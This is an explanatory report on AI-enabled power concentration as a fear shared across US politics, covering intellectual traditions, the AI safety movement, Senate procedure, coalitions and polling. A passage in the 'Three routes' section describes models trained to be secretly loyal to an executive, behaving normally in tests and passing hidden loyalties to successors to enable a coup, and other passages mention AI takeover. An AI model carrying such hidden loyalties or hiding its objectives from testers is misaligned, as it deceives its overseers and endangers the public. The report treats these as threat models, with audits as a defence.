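# AI-enabled power concentration as a concern shared by left and right

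## What AI-enabled power concentration is and who fears it

AI-enabled power concentration is the possibility that artificial intelligence lets a small group of people gain large, unchecked power over everyone else. The group might be the executives of one AI company, a head of state with a few loyal officials, or a mix of the two. People with very different politics hold some version of this fear. In the United States, they include Bernie Sanders, the democratic socialist senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Donald Trump. Both warned about AI at the same event in Washington in September 2026. Campaigners disagree about whether this shared fear can hold a political alliance together and what such an alliance would do about the other dangers of AI.

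Rose Hadshar sets out the idea at length in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on which problems to work on in their careers. She considers the extreme case, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. Power is far less concentrated today. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in the equivalent of about 0.6% of world output, and more than two billion people live in electoral democracies. Hadshar covers only power held by people. She treats an AI system escaping human control and taking power for itself as a separate case, though she concedes that many scenarios would involve some of both.

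### What automated labour changes

Rulers and companies have always needed other people's cooperation. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Workers can refuse, leak or strike, so whoever leads a large undertaking has to persuade them that it is good, or at least tolerable. This constrains leaders only weakly, since plenty of tyrants have found willing staff. 80,000 Hours' profile argues that if AI systems could do the work, a small group could carry out very large projects without persuading anybody.

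Governments also have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, since healthy and contented people work better, pay more tax and rebel less. Automation could remove this incentive. In remarks that appear in Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says that democracy's balance of power assumes the average person has economic leverage. He is an interested party, since he is one of the people who would gain power, but he has also said he is uneasy about how quickly and accidentally it has concentrated, according to Fortune (2026).

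Hadshar adds two reasons why the gains might go to very few. First, companies already use some models internally without releasing them, and access to the best systems could narrow further as they grow more dangerous. Second, the first developer to automate AI research might pull far ahead, because each generation of AI would speed up work on the next. This could eventually produce superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work.

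None of this has to happen, since the feedback loop may stall or competition may keep strong models in many hands. The timing is also uncertain. In a survey that Hadshar cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the automation of every occupation, the date was 2116.

### Three routes

The most direct route is to seize an existing institution. Suppose the head of an AI company has its models trained to be secretly loyal to him. The models behave normally in tests, help to build the next generation and pass the loyalty on, and eventually an army buys systems descended from them. He could then stage a coup without winning over any officers. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, though so far only basic ones that are easy to detect. 80,000 Hours' profile leaves open how hard advanced ones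 would be to detect. Even without AI, a coup can succeed with very few soldiers if nobody else with a gun intervenes. In 1967, sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin.

A company or country could also leave existing institutions in place and become too rich for them to control. Roughly half of world output, some $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. A firm with a monopoly on AI that did the same work could collect a good part of that sum, reinvest it and, if it kept growing faster than everyone else, end up with nearly all the world's resources. Parliaments would still meet, but they might be unable to carry out any decision the firm disliked. Hadshar thinks the actor would have to start with more than half of world output, give up gains from trade and stop the technology from leaking, and she calls all the economic routes quite speculative. A milder version, in which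 a government gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies and caters to them instead of its voters, looks easier to reach.

In the third route, people become less able to understand what is happening and to organise against it. Hadshar imagines two AI companies, Apex and Paradox, whose merger would control 60% of the computing power behind American AI. When the president proposes to block it, citizens ask their AI advisers what to think. Most of the advisers run on Apex or Paradox models, and they argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest. Careless training could produce such a bias without anyone planning it. Hadshar doubts that this route alone would lead to extreme concentration, but it would weaken resistance to the other two.

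One argument for having a single AI developer is that it would face no race tempting it to skimp on safety, and fewer people could get access to AI capable of helping to make bioweapons. Hadshar replies that there are other ways to manage those risks and that the scramble for sole control would itself be dangerous, but she leaves the net effect open. Her profile also raises a difficulty that matters more for politics. Stricter government oversight of AI companies makes a power grab by an executive harder but may make one by an official easier. People who fear concentrated power equally can therefore want opposite laws, depending on whether they distrust executives or officials more.

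### Three traditions that distrust concentrated power

Libertarians and many conservatives distrust the state above all, and their classic argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Road to Serfdom*, published in 1944 and condensed for *Reader's Digest* the next year, Hayek (1945) answered socialists who hoped to abolish private power by handing it to society. He wrote that this transfer leaves power "infinitely heightened", because a single body now holds what many people used to hold separately. He argued that a millionaire employer has much less power over a worker than the lowest official backed by the coercive power of the state. His remedy was competition under fixed general rules, and he thought breaking up monopolies was a proper task of government. In his argument, private property protects freedom only because many people hold it independently of one another. By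 that reasoning, one company that owned most of the world's working AI would threaten freedom about as much as a central planning board.

Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, applied this outlook to AI in Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*. He had read an article by Sanders that expressed fears he shared, including mass job losses and a handful of unaccountable technology executives. Kendal has spent years fighting what he calls Big Tech censorship, so he fears platforms as well as governments, and he wants AI free of ideological influence from Beijing, Silicon Valley or Washington. He expects to disagree with Sanders quickly about remedies. He is reluctant to call for new regulation and instead wants "hard, nonnegotiable safeguards" in the design of AI systems to guarantee free speech, due process, privacy and equal treatment. Kendal complains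 that Sanders never says how Congress should act, but he is also unclear about who would enforce the safeguards, if not a regulator.

Progressives look first at corporations. Their classic text is *Other People's Money, and How the Bankers Use It*, by Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who later sat on the Supreme Court. Brandeis (1914) attacked the "Money Trust", the few investment bankers around J. P. Morgan who had come to direct railways, banks and insurers, and concluded that "We must break the Money Trust or the Money Trust will break us." He worried more about the bankers' control than their wealth. Morgan had paid about $3 million for a majority of the shares in Equitable, a life insurer. The dividend was less than an eighth of one per cent a year, but the shares gave Morgan command of more than $500 million in assets. Brandeis likened the bankers' rise to that of Augustus in Rome, who gradually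 took over functions that are harmless when different people perform them. He added that the framers of the US Constitution had separated the powers of government with the same danger in mind.

Hayek and Brandeis both fear a single body holding powers that many people used to exercise separately. They disagree about whether that body is more likely to be a planning board, as Hayek thought, or a bank, as Brandeis did.

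The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, makes a modern version of Brandeis's case in its report *Artificial Power*. The institute's researchers regard AI as fundamentally a matter of power concentrated in Big Tech, since even well-funded newcomers depend on the largest firms for computing power and access to customers. They call for worker organising over how employers use AI, firm legal limits on the most harmful uses, and the break-up of concentrated corporate power. They also worry about the state, especially when immigration authorities use AI or officials cite it to justify cutting public services.

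Unlike Hadshar, whose mechanism requires AI that can replace most workers, these researchers say their case holds whether or not the technology works well. They treat artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, as a myth that serves the companies claiming to build it. A progressive can therefore firmly oppose concentrated AI power and still think that talk of superintelligence is a distraction.

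Populists are harder to classify, because populism can be left-wing or right-wing and by itself implies little about what kind of society its supporters want. The most widely accepted definition among scholars comes from the political scientist Cas Mudde, who describes populism as the view that society is divided into a pure people and a corrupt elite, and that politics should express the people's general will. The division is moral, so money or office alone does not put someone in the elite, which is why very rich men can lead populist parties. Most populists combine this outlook with a fuller ideology, such as socialism on the left or nativism on the right.

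If Mudde is right, a populist can accept concentrated power as long as the right person holds it. Bannon fits this description fairly well. In an interview for OPB's *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (2025), he described the magnates of Wall Street and Silicon Valley as oligarchs with a "concentration of wealth and power". About a year later, he told Blaze Media that the fundamental question about AI was whether the "tech bros" or the American people control the country. But the remedies he described in NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026) begin with immediate executive action by the president, followed by a regulator something like the old Atomic Energy Commission. He also wants to cut China off from American technology. The executive action and the regulator would have alarmed Hayek. Bannon does share one suspicion with free-market conservatives,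 that the largest AI companies welcome regulation because it would give them a "moat" against smaller rivals.

| Tradition | Whom it fears | Harm it expects | Remedy it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian and conservative | The state first, then platforms that censor | Coercion and the loss of individual freedom | Competition, constitutional safeguards, little new regulation |
| Progressive | Large technology companies and their owners | Oligarchy, with insecure and closely watched workers | Break-ups, firm legal limits, organised labour |
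| Populist, in Bannon's version | A corrupt elite of technology billionaires, and China | The people lose control of their country | Executive action, a strong regulator, exclusion of China |

Politicians mix these positions, and the American right includes several of them. Perrotta (2026), in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*, reported that a colleague counted four coalitions competing for Trump's attention on AI. Three had united against the fourth, the Silicon Valley investors who want faster development.

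### The AI safety movement and the dispute

The AI safety movement came to the subject from a different concern. Its researchers, funders and campaigners worry mainly about catastrophic AI risk, the risk that advanced AI kills very many people or permanently takes control of the future from humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state the bleakest view in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a superintelligence to wipe people out, probably as a side effect of pursuing some goal of its own.

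The movement's public campaigners include the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that AFP's *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment* (2026) describes as focused on reducing existential risks from powerful technologies. In March 2023 it circulated an open letter asking for a six-month halt to AI training, which the companies ignored. Hundreds of public figures, including Bannon, signed its October 2025 petition for a ban on research towards superintelligence, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

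80,000 Hours is also part of the movement, and it ranks a takeover by AI systems as its top problem. Concentration of power in human hands is a small field by comparison. Hadshar knew of a few dozen people working on it, at organisations such as the research group Forethought. As of September 2025, she knew of only one public round of grants for this work, worth $4 million.

People disagree about whether the specialism should grow. Some in the movement say that counting power concentration as a catastrophic AI risk would weaken the cause's focus, credibility or cross-party support, which this report calls the dilution objection. Others favour the power framing, which presents AI risk as a question of who will hold power and who can check them, because it gives people like Kendal, Bannon and the AI Now researchers a reason to work together. Their own words show that they share a fear, but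 they distrust different people, some of their remedies would undo one another, and AI Now's researchers reject much of the talk of superintelligence from which the movement starts. A better test of such an alliance is whether its members, when they try to get something done, name the same holder of power, accept the same remedy and still have catastrophic AI risk among their demands at the end.

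### How Congress passes and blocks laws

In the United States, the rules of Congress determine how broad an alliance to pass a law has to be. A bill needs a simple majority in both the House of Representatives and the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Opponents in the Senate can prolong debate on most bills, and ending it takes 60 of the 100 votes. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so an ordinary bill on AI needs votes from senators of both parties.

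This makes it easier to block a bill than to pass one. Forty-one senators can form a blocking coalition even if each has a different reason for opposing the bill, but an enacting coalition, one large enough to pass a law, has to agree on a single text. A progressive who wants to break up the AI companies and a conservative who wants no new agency may well vote against the same industry bill without ever agreeing on one of their own.

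Budget bills can pass the Senate without the usual 60 votes. Under a procedure called reconciliation, debate is limited and a simple majority is enough, with the vice-president breaking a tie. A party that controls Congress can then pass much of its programme alone. But the bill's provisions must concern federal money. Any senator can challenge a provision that has no effect on the budget or only an incidental one, and setting the challenge aside takes 60 votes. Drafters who want to include a policy in such a bill therefore tie it to spending, for example by offering a grant only to states that don't regulate AI.

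A condition of that kind works much like preemption, in which a federal rule stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. The Constitution places federal law above state law, so Congress may preempt the states across most of the economy. It can set a national standard in place of state laws, or forbid the states to act and set no standard. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Congress declined to impose a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Trump then tried to get the same result by executive order in December 2025. An order can tell federal agencies to sue a state or withhold discretionary money from it, but it cannot cancel a state's law without authority from Congress.

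## The argument that the power framing divides, and the reply

A campaign that needs 60 votes in the Senate needs support from both parties, and the main practical worry behind the dilution objection is losing that support. Talk of oligarchs may make AI risk sound like one more left-wing cause, or bring in allies who care about other things and eventually drop catastrophic AI risk. Some of the most energetic opponents of AI laws say that they too fear concentrated power, which is awkward for people who favour the power framing.

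### The climate precedent

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* is about polarisation, the process by which a position becomes a mark of belonging to one party. The essay was published on LessWrong, an online forum where many people in the AI safety movement write. Its author imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and raises money to deflect it, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform, and people begin to wonder whether the asteroid is real.

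The author objects to less than the essay's title suggests. The author accepts that AI safety is political, since its supporters ask governments to regulate computing power, control exports and sign treaties with rivals, and calls this "load-bearing" politics. "Hobby" politics is everything the cause doesn't need, such as a researcher's opinions on housing, immigration or the Middle East. The author argues that each of those opinions puts off some people who might otherwise have listened, which hurts the whole movement.

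Climate change is a warning that even a message as universal as campaigners could want can become partisan. According to the essay, carbon taxes and drilling limits threatened particular industries, which spent decades and billions of dollars portraying climate change as a left-wing obsession. The left also already liked the remedies, such as regulation and international coordination. Activists then took up one unrelated cause after another, and sceptical Republicans concluded that climate policy came as part of a package they disliked.

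How much of this applies to AI depends on which of these causes made climate partisan, and the essay gives no way to tell. AI licensing would face industry opposition and sound left-wing even if nobody mentioned concentrated power, because it threatens very rich companies and is a form of regulation. Campaigners control only which side issues they take up. One commenter thinks the essay ties climate to party too tightly, since almost half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, support climate action. That is a fair point about Britain, but it doesn't help an American campaigner who needs Republican senators' votes.

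The author names two central aims for the mission, that humanity does not die and that it is not "fully disempowered". Extreme power concentration falls within that mission on any natural reading, because nearly everyone else would be powerless if a few executives commanded an automated army and an automated economy. Ordinary corporate influence fits less clearly.

A more practical test is whether the movement would need a given measure anyway. Audits for secret loyalties pass this test. They check a model for objectives that its developers did not openly choose, and 80,000 Hours notes that they make it harder for both people and AI systems to tamper with its objectives. Transparency rules and whistleblower protections also pass. Breaking up the largest technology companies does not, whatever its merits, and it could add competitors to the race that the movement wants to slow.

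The essay's advice supports the power framing more than its title does. The essay recommends finding champions in both parties and making arguments that give each side its own reason to care. Concentrated power does this better than extinction, since a conservative can start from distrust of the state and a progressive from distrust of corporations. But voters who hear a speech about oligarchs won't separate the claims the argument depends on from the rest. If Bernie Sanders gives the speech, many Republicans will probably hear a familiar attack on the rich.

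Commenters disagreed about whether to avoid the left. One argued that the movement's aversion to the left had done real harm, because people who worried about AI but didn't share the left's suspicion of profit went to work for the AI companies. The author replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam. AI Now's researchers hold a more careful version of that view, and anyone who shares it has little reason to spend political effort on superintelligence. The author also named several Republicans who worry about AI, including Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, and noted that their party would hold the presidency until at least 2028.

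### Whether allies push extinction aside

A movement could stay bipartisan and still drift from its original purpose. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI policy, made this case in September 2025 in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Leicht argues that complicated arguments about loss of control don't bring people out to protest, so organisers would have to draw on feelings that people already have about jobs, the environment, inequality or technology companies. Members would then commit to specific demands and judge the movement by its progress on them, so changing a demand would feel like betrayal.

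Leicht thinks AI safety has to keep changing its demands. A campaign that had settled on a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, or on a particular threshold of training compute would by now be asking for something unworkable. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, either, whereas road-safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. Leicht expects members of the movement to drift towards neighbouring causes that are more popular and easier to explain. Politicians could then satisfy them with a law that regulates AI in some way but does nothing to prevent catastrophe.

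He would say much the same about a movement that talked only of extinction. But he lists anti-corporate feeling and worry about inequality among the sentiments that could take over a movement, and the power framing appeals directly to both. He prefers narrow groups that speak for people with a particular stake, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress on legislation about child sexual abuse material. A group like that has no broad platform for anyone to capture. It also doesn't exist mainly to prevent extinction, so Leicht's plan leaves that job to the experts already doing it.

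Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, thinks that experts alone will lose. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he says Leicht's outlook is typical of the movement's "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will legislate on AI sooner or later, and that the law will reflect whichever organised groups take part. Since the AI safety movement can't match the companies' money, he thinks it needs allies who can lend it their power. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these issues symptoms of a deeper problem, which is that unaccountable billionaires want to concentrate power in their companies. In his view, people who fear extinction have been fighting that problem all along.

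Another advocate makes a milder version of the point in *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay argues that many worries about AI lead to similar policies, and that concentrated power and wealth may be the most widely shared worry, even among people whose reasons differ. Without a shared concern, a movement would have nothing to unite it. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes little cohesion among Hollywood writers striking over AI clauses, towns protesting against a data centre and researchers writing about the singularity.

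McCoy can also point out that extinction already ranks last among the public's worries about AI, according to a poll that Transformer cites, so the issue has little public support to lose. The ranking also suggests that his allies would give up their demands about extinction first in a negotiation.

McCoy's diagnosis also leaves out the possibility that an elected government or a modest, well-run company could build a system that it failed to control. The "anyone" in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes fully accountable people. Taking power away from billionaires might slow the race, but the technical problem would remain. A campaigner who accepts his diagnosis could therefore be content with a publicly owned superintelligence project, which Yudkowsky and Soares would regard as just as deadly.

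McCoy had a chance to try his approach at the campaign group Humans First. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, incubated the group and supported it with a loan. Humans First launched in March 2026 with a left wing led by McCoy and a right wing led by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party organiser who had helped to arrange the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. In April it became purely conservative, with Kremer as chair. By the summer the left wing was still becoming a separate organisation and McCoy had left, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Joe Allen, the conservative writer who had championed the idea, also left because of the split.

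Kremer attributed the split to a lack of trust. Her supporters like Trump, but McCoy's don't, and people in a movement have to trust those they work with. Criticism from pro-industry conservatives whom the president listens to also seems to have been a major cause. One organisation over a few months isn't much evidence, and the formal split may have changed little, since each wing had always spoken to its own supporters. Still, a common enemy was not enough to keep left and right in the same organisation for more than about a month. As for displacement, Humans First has moved towards opposing data centres, much as Leicht would have predicted, but Kremer still lobbies Congress on AI safety.

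Some on the left object to such alliances because of what the allies want. Spitfire News reported that a Humans First organiser had praised Blackburn's proposed national framework for AI. McCoy spoke at a Humans First town hall of making "weird bedfellows". Blackburn also co-sponsors the Kids Online Safety Act, and Spitfire's reporter wrote that the senator had strongly hinted that its purpose was to limit what children can read online about transgender people. A progressive who accepts Spitfire's view of the bill would see Blackburn as wanting to replace one unaccountable power over speech with another.

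Leicht had also warned that opponents would use the funding of any organised movement to discredit genuine public support. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* presents Humans First as a vehicle for effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much AI safety work. The charge has some basis. The loan is real, Kremer would not say how large it is, and by early 2024 the Center for AI Safety had received more than $10.5 million from the funder now called Coefficient Giving, which has roots in effective altruism. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main backer. A hostile senator can use these ties as an excuse to ignore the protesters, even though the ties don't show that the protesters are insincere.

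### Warnings that could backfire

Rose Hadshar's profile makes the fullest case for worrying about concentrated power and gives some of the best reasons to be careful when discussing it. People who expect to gain from concentration could organise against safeguards once they hear about them. Detailed accounts of how a small group might take control could give that group ideas. The warning could also start a scramble. If the head of one company believes that a rival is about to gain permanent control, he may see holding back as surrender and cut corners on safety to get there first, even if he has no wish to rule anyone.

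Something similar has happened before. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller about the danger that advanced AI might destroy humanity, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer. The book was mainly about AI escaping control, so the risk isn't specific to the power framing, and the movement has already taken it once by talking about extinction.

80,000 Hours suggests less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs", and work that a power-seeker would find hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency measures. Hadshar also thinks most people should keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly. One strong reason for optimism, in her view, is that almost everyone would lose if a single small group won. That includes most people who are powerful today, so most of them have an interest in mutual restraint.

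Her advice fits badly with a popular campaign. Kremer told Transformer that Big Tech had "bought off everybody", a message that draws more people to a rally than a call for alignment audits would. The version of the power framing that mobilises voters is therefore also the one most likely to provoke the people it describes. But AI executives already know that their technology may bring power, since Amodei discusses it in public. The warning seems more dangerous when governments hear it, because an official who is told that whoever leads in AI may control the future could easily decide that his own country should lead.

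Oversight of companies can also backfire, Hadshar warns, by giving officials more power. Suppose Congress creates an agency that inspects every advanced model before release. If the agency is badly designed, the president, who appoints its head, could ask for quick approvals for friendly companies and long delays for the rest.

Some measures in the profile avoid this by dividing access. Developers could share their most dangerous capabilities with several trusted bodies at once, including Congress and outside auditors. Contracts between companies and governments could prevent either side from gaining too much influence, and developers could train AI systems to follow the law. Other democracies could host data centres, so that no single country decided who may run AI. Hayek and Brandeis might both have approved of divided access, but it is harder to reduce to a slogan than "regulate AI" or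 "hands off AI", and it relies on institutions that many populists despise.

### The same fear as an argument against AI laws

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Many libertarians saw this as a proposal to concentrate power. Developers would need official permission to do what anyone may do now. A large company can pay for the lawyers and safety tests, but a small laboratory or a university often can't. Licensing would probably leave a few big firms that owe their position to the government. Officials would then have to pressure only those firms to make models refuse certain questions or report certain users.

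Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are especially hard to license. Their developers can't monitor users or recall a model after release, so a strict licence could amount to a ban. A libertarian would see that as removing a safeguard, because when thousands of people hold copies of a capable model, no executive or official can switch them all off or alter them all to favour one side. The argument resembles Hayek's defence of private property.

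There are two main replies. The first is that copying a model does not spread the computers needed to run it, so someone who can run a million copies still has far more power than someone with one copy on a laptop. The second is that nobody can recall an open-weight model that turns out to help with making bioweapons. 80,000 Hours favours sharing strong capabilities widely whenever this is safe, and the disagreement is mostly about how often it will be safe. Two people who fear concentrated power equally can disagree about open weights because they differ on whether the next model will be safe to release.

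Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, gives opponents a second argument. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Bannon's suspicion that AI companies want a "moat" is a popular form of this, and Altman's testimony made it easy to believe. Yet the companies also fight regulation. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, described Trump's order of December 2025 against state AI laws as a gift to industry lobbyists who wanted to avoid any constraints. (Nathan Sanders should not be confused with the senator.)

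Both accounts can be true. A company welcomes rules that burden its rivals more than itself and resists rules that do the opposite, so it matters a great deal whom a rule applies to. Requiring all developers to hold a licence would help the incumbents. A duty to publish safety tests that applied only above a very large amount of training computation would fall on the incumbents and spare small firms, although such a threshold would go out of date, as Leicht says. The capture argument is therefore good against broad licensing but fairly weak against disclosure by the largest developers.

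Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, makes an extreme version of this argument. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, he said that the usual proposal for controlling dangerous AI leads to a world government that oversees every computer and logs every keystroke. Thiel, who is a Christian, thinks the Antichrist could come to power by talking constantly about existential risk. The argument has force even without the theology, because a danger to all humanity would be an extremely good excuse for unlimited power, and people could not escape a global authority by moving to another country.

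International agreements on AI don't necessarily need a world government. Rival states have signed arms-control treaties and inspected each other's compliance, and a treaty on large data centres could work in a similar way, although hidden computers may be harder to find than missiles. Douthat also suggested to Thiel that his Antichrist might find Palantir useful. Thiel's companies build tools that a tyrant would want, yet he worries much more about regulators and treaty-makers concentrating power than about investors like himself doing so.

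Critics can also apply the power framing to the AI safety movement. Dossier calls its agenda "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language". Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, makes a gentler point in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, which describes the AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking" because its members raise a great deal of money, seek influence in governments and companies, and try to control how developers shape the values of AI systems. He doesn't accuse them of selfishness, but outsiders can't see their motives, and someone who simply wanted power could behave the same way. Campaigners who warn about small unaccountable groups should therefore expect questions about their own accountability.

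A further difficulty is that populists who attack technology companies may weaken the only institutions able to restrain those companies. In *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (Social Europe, 2026), Piergiuseppe Fortunato, an economist at the United Nations, argues that populists and big technology companies both dislike regulators, independent courts and international bodies. Populist leaders see them as obstacles to decisive action, and companies see them as obstacles to growth. Sanders and Schneier describe a courtship between Trump's movement and the big technology firms, in which he sacrifices consumers' interests to benefit the companies. They also expect some of his supporters to resist. Bannon already does, though he too would start with executive action.

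### How people agree for different reasons

People who disagree this deeply still pass laws together. In his Harvard lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) calls the usual method an incompletely theorised agreement. People accept a particular result and a narrow reason for it, and leave their deeper principles out of the discussion. For example, three people can support the same law to protect an endangered species, one because humans have duties to nature, another because losing the species would unsettle an ecosystem, and a third because the species might yield a medicine.

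Sunstein also describes agreements on vague principles. Legislators have often been able to create a regulatory agency only by agreeing that its rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable". Others then had to decide what those words meant, and the dispute resumed. "AI must not concentrate power" is similarly vague, and Bernie Sanders and Donald Kendal could both endorse it today. A rule that no AI company may fire an employee for reporting a safety problem to Congress is far more specific, and a senator can support it out of distrust of executives, concern for workers or fear of human extinction.

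In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommend incompletely theorised agreements for AI policy, but mainly as a stopgap when action is urgent and deeper agreement is far off. They warn that sloppy wording can hide that there is no agreement. Their example is a statement that developers should ensure responsible AI development, which hardly anyone would refuse to sign and which would change very little.

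The philosopher John Rawls had a more ambitious idea, the overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same basic principles of justice, each for their own reasons. Sunstein says that Rawls was more interested in people who disagree about particulars but agree on abstractions, and that his own interest is in the reverse. Rawls also distinguished such a consensus from a truce, which the parties keep only while neither is strong enough to break it. A conservative who wants to restrain AI companies only while their executives favour Democrats has agreed to a truce.

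Some apparent agreements are even weaker, because the two sides vote together for contradictory reasons. *Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) studies votes of this kind, in which people at opposite ends of politics oppose the moderates. For example, a moderate bill to regulate AI might lose because the far left finds it too weak and the far right wants no regulation at all. Standard methods of estimating ideology from votes can't represent this pattern, because they assume that the chance of a yes vote either rises or falls steadily from left to right. They may wrongly place a radical who often votes with the other party among the moderates. The paper's model allows for the pattern.

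In Sunstein's examples, people share at least a narrow reason for the result. When the left and right ends of the political spectrum vote against the same bill for different reasons, they agree only on rejecting it. That is enough to block a bill, but it gives them no shared basis for writing one.

### A Senate of three groups

A hypothetical Senate of 100 members illustrates the difference. In it, 35 members fear companies most, 25 fear the state most, and 40 fear neither. Those 40 like the AI industry as it is and oppose new limits on companies or government. All members vote according to these views, regardless of party.

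| Proposal | 35 who fear companies | 25 who fear the state | 40 who fear neither | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt AI companies from state law | No | No | Yes | 40 |
| Create a federal licensing agency | Yes | No | No | 35 |
| Limit government surveillance | Yes, if they join | Yes | No | 60, or 25 without the first group |

The exemption loses by 60 to 40. Senators who fear companies vote against it because it would free the firms from the rules that bind them, and those who fear the state don't want Washington to override local governments. Blocking the bill takes 41 votes, which neither group has alone. Together they could lose 19 votes and still block it. In a budget bill, where a simple majority is enough, they could lose only nine.

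The licensing agency then gets 35 votes. The 25 senators who helped defeat the exemption now vote with the industry's supporters, because they fear the agency for the same reason they feared the exemption. The second result would be hard to explain if the first vote had been a bipartisan revolt against AI companies.

The limit on surveillance would get exactly 60 votes if all the senators who fear companies joined, so it can't lose any of them. They might well join, since people who distrust corporations often distrust the police and the intelligence agencies too. But this would be a secondary fear for them, and they may want something in return for their votes. If the president vetoed the bill, supporters would need 67 votes, so they would have to win over at least seven of the 40 senators who fear neither companies nor the government.

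The two worried groups could also trade. A single bill could combine the agency with the surveillance limits and pass with 60 votes if all 25 senators who fear the state agreed to create a body they consider dangerous. A weaker bill might be easier to pass. If its drafters replaced the licence with a duty to publish safety tests, and 20 of the 25 accepted this, the bill would have 55 votes. It would need five more from the senators who fear neither, and they would ask to weaken it further. By the time it passed, it might no longer contain anything that would stop a company from building a dangerous system.

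The group sizes in this example are made up, and real senators don't divide so neatly, because they have donors, party leaders and more than one fear. But the example shows why a large vote against something is poor evidence that the same people could pass a law.

### Four questions for the cases

Even an alliance that passes laws may be of little use to the AI safety movement, because left and right could agree on an excellent law on surveillance or jobs and leave the danger of extinction where it was. Four questions show how far an alliance has got:

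1. Do left and right share the fear? Their own words should show that they worry about AI giving a few people unchecked power. Anger about electricity bills doesn't count, however reasonable it is.
2. Do they fear the same holder of power? One side may mean the heads of AI companies while the other means federal officials, moderators of online speech or the Chinese government.
3. Do they want the same remedy? The best evidence is a single text that both sides have voted for, or at least signed, and that is specific enough to rule something out.
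4. Does catastrophic AI risk stay among the demands? A mention in a speech isn't enough. The final text should ask for something that would make it less likely that advanced AI kills very many people or takes control of the future.

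## What voters of each party say in polls and message tests

An alliance against concentrated AI power would be easier to build if voters in both parties wanted one, because politicians respond to voters at least some of the time. Many polls suggest that voters do. But campaigners often confuse three things that polls and experiments measure: whether voters agree with a statement, whether they think it is important, and whether a message about it changes their minds or leads them to act. Voters can agree with a statement without thinking it important, and those who do think it important may still not change their minds or act after hearing a speech about it.

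### Agreement with the principle

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Respondents read pairs of opposing statements and chose the one they agreed with more. They preferred the statement against AI monopolies to its opposite by 69% to 16%, and the statement for human control of AI by 77% to 11%.

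The Future of Life Institute has a stake in the result, because it campaigns for strict limits on AI and published the poll alongside the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose principles the questions restate. It also published the full wording in *AI Principles* (2026), so anyone can judge the questions. The statement against monopolies combines three ideas: AI must not concentrate control in a few hands, its benefits should be widely shared, and the public should guide big decisions about it. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing with any of these. The opposing statement says that AI will concentrate anyway, because it needs so much computing power and money, and that policy should not punish size with "heavy antitrust or forced sharing". A free-market conservative who dislikes both monopolies and antitrust suits has no good option, and may well choose the first statement because it proposes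 nothing specific.

The poll also asked people how strongly they agreed with individual principles. Voters seem to dislike concentrated AI power, but less intensely than they want powerful AI to have an off-switch. Forty-nine per cent strongly agreed that AI monopolies must be avoided, another 20% somewhat agreed, and nearly a quarter were unsure. By comparison, 69% strongly agreed and 14% somewhat agreed that operators must be able to shut down powerful AI promptly. Only 40% strongly agreed that decisions about AI's role in society should need democratic support.

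A proposal to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it also got 69% agreement, the same as the principle about monopolies. On this evidence, a campaigner wouldn't win more agreement by talking about monopolies instead of superintelligence. Some people favour the power framing because they think catastrophic AI risk is too strange for ordinary voters, and this result counts slightly against their reasoning.

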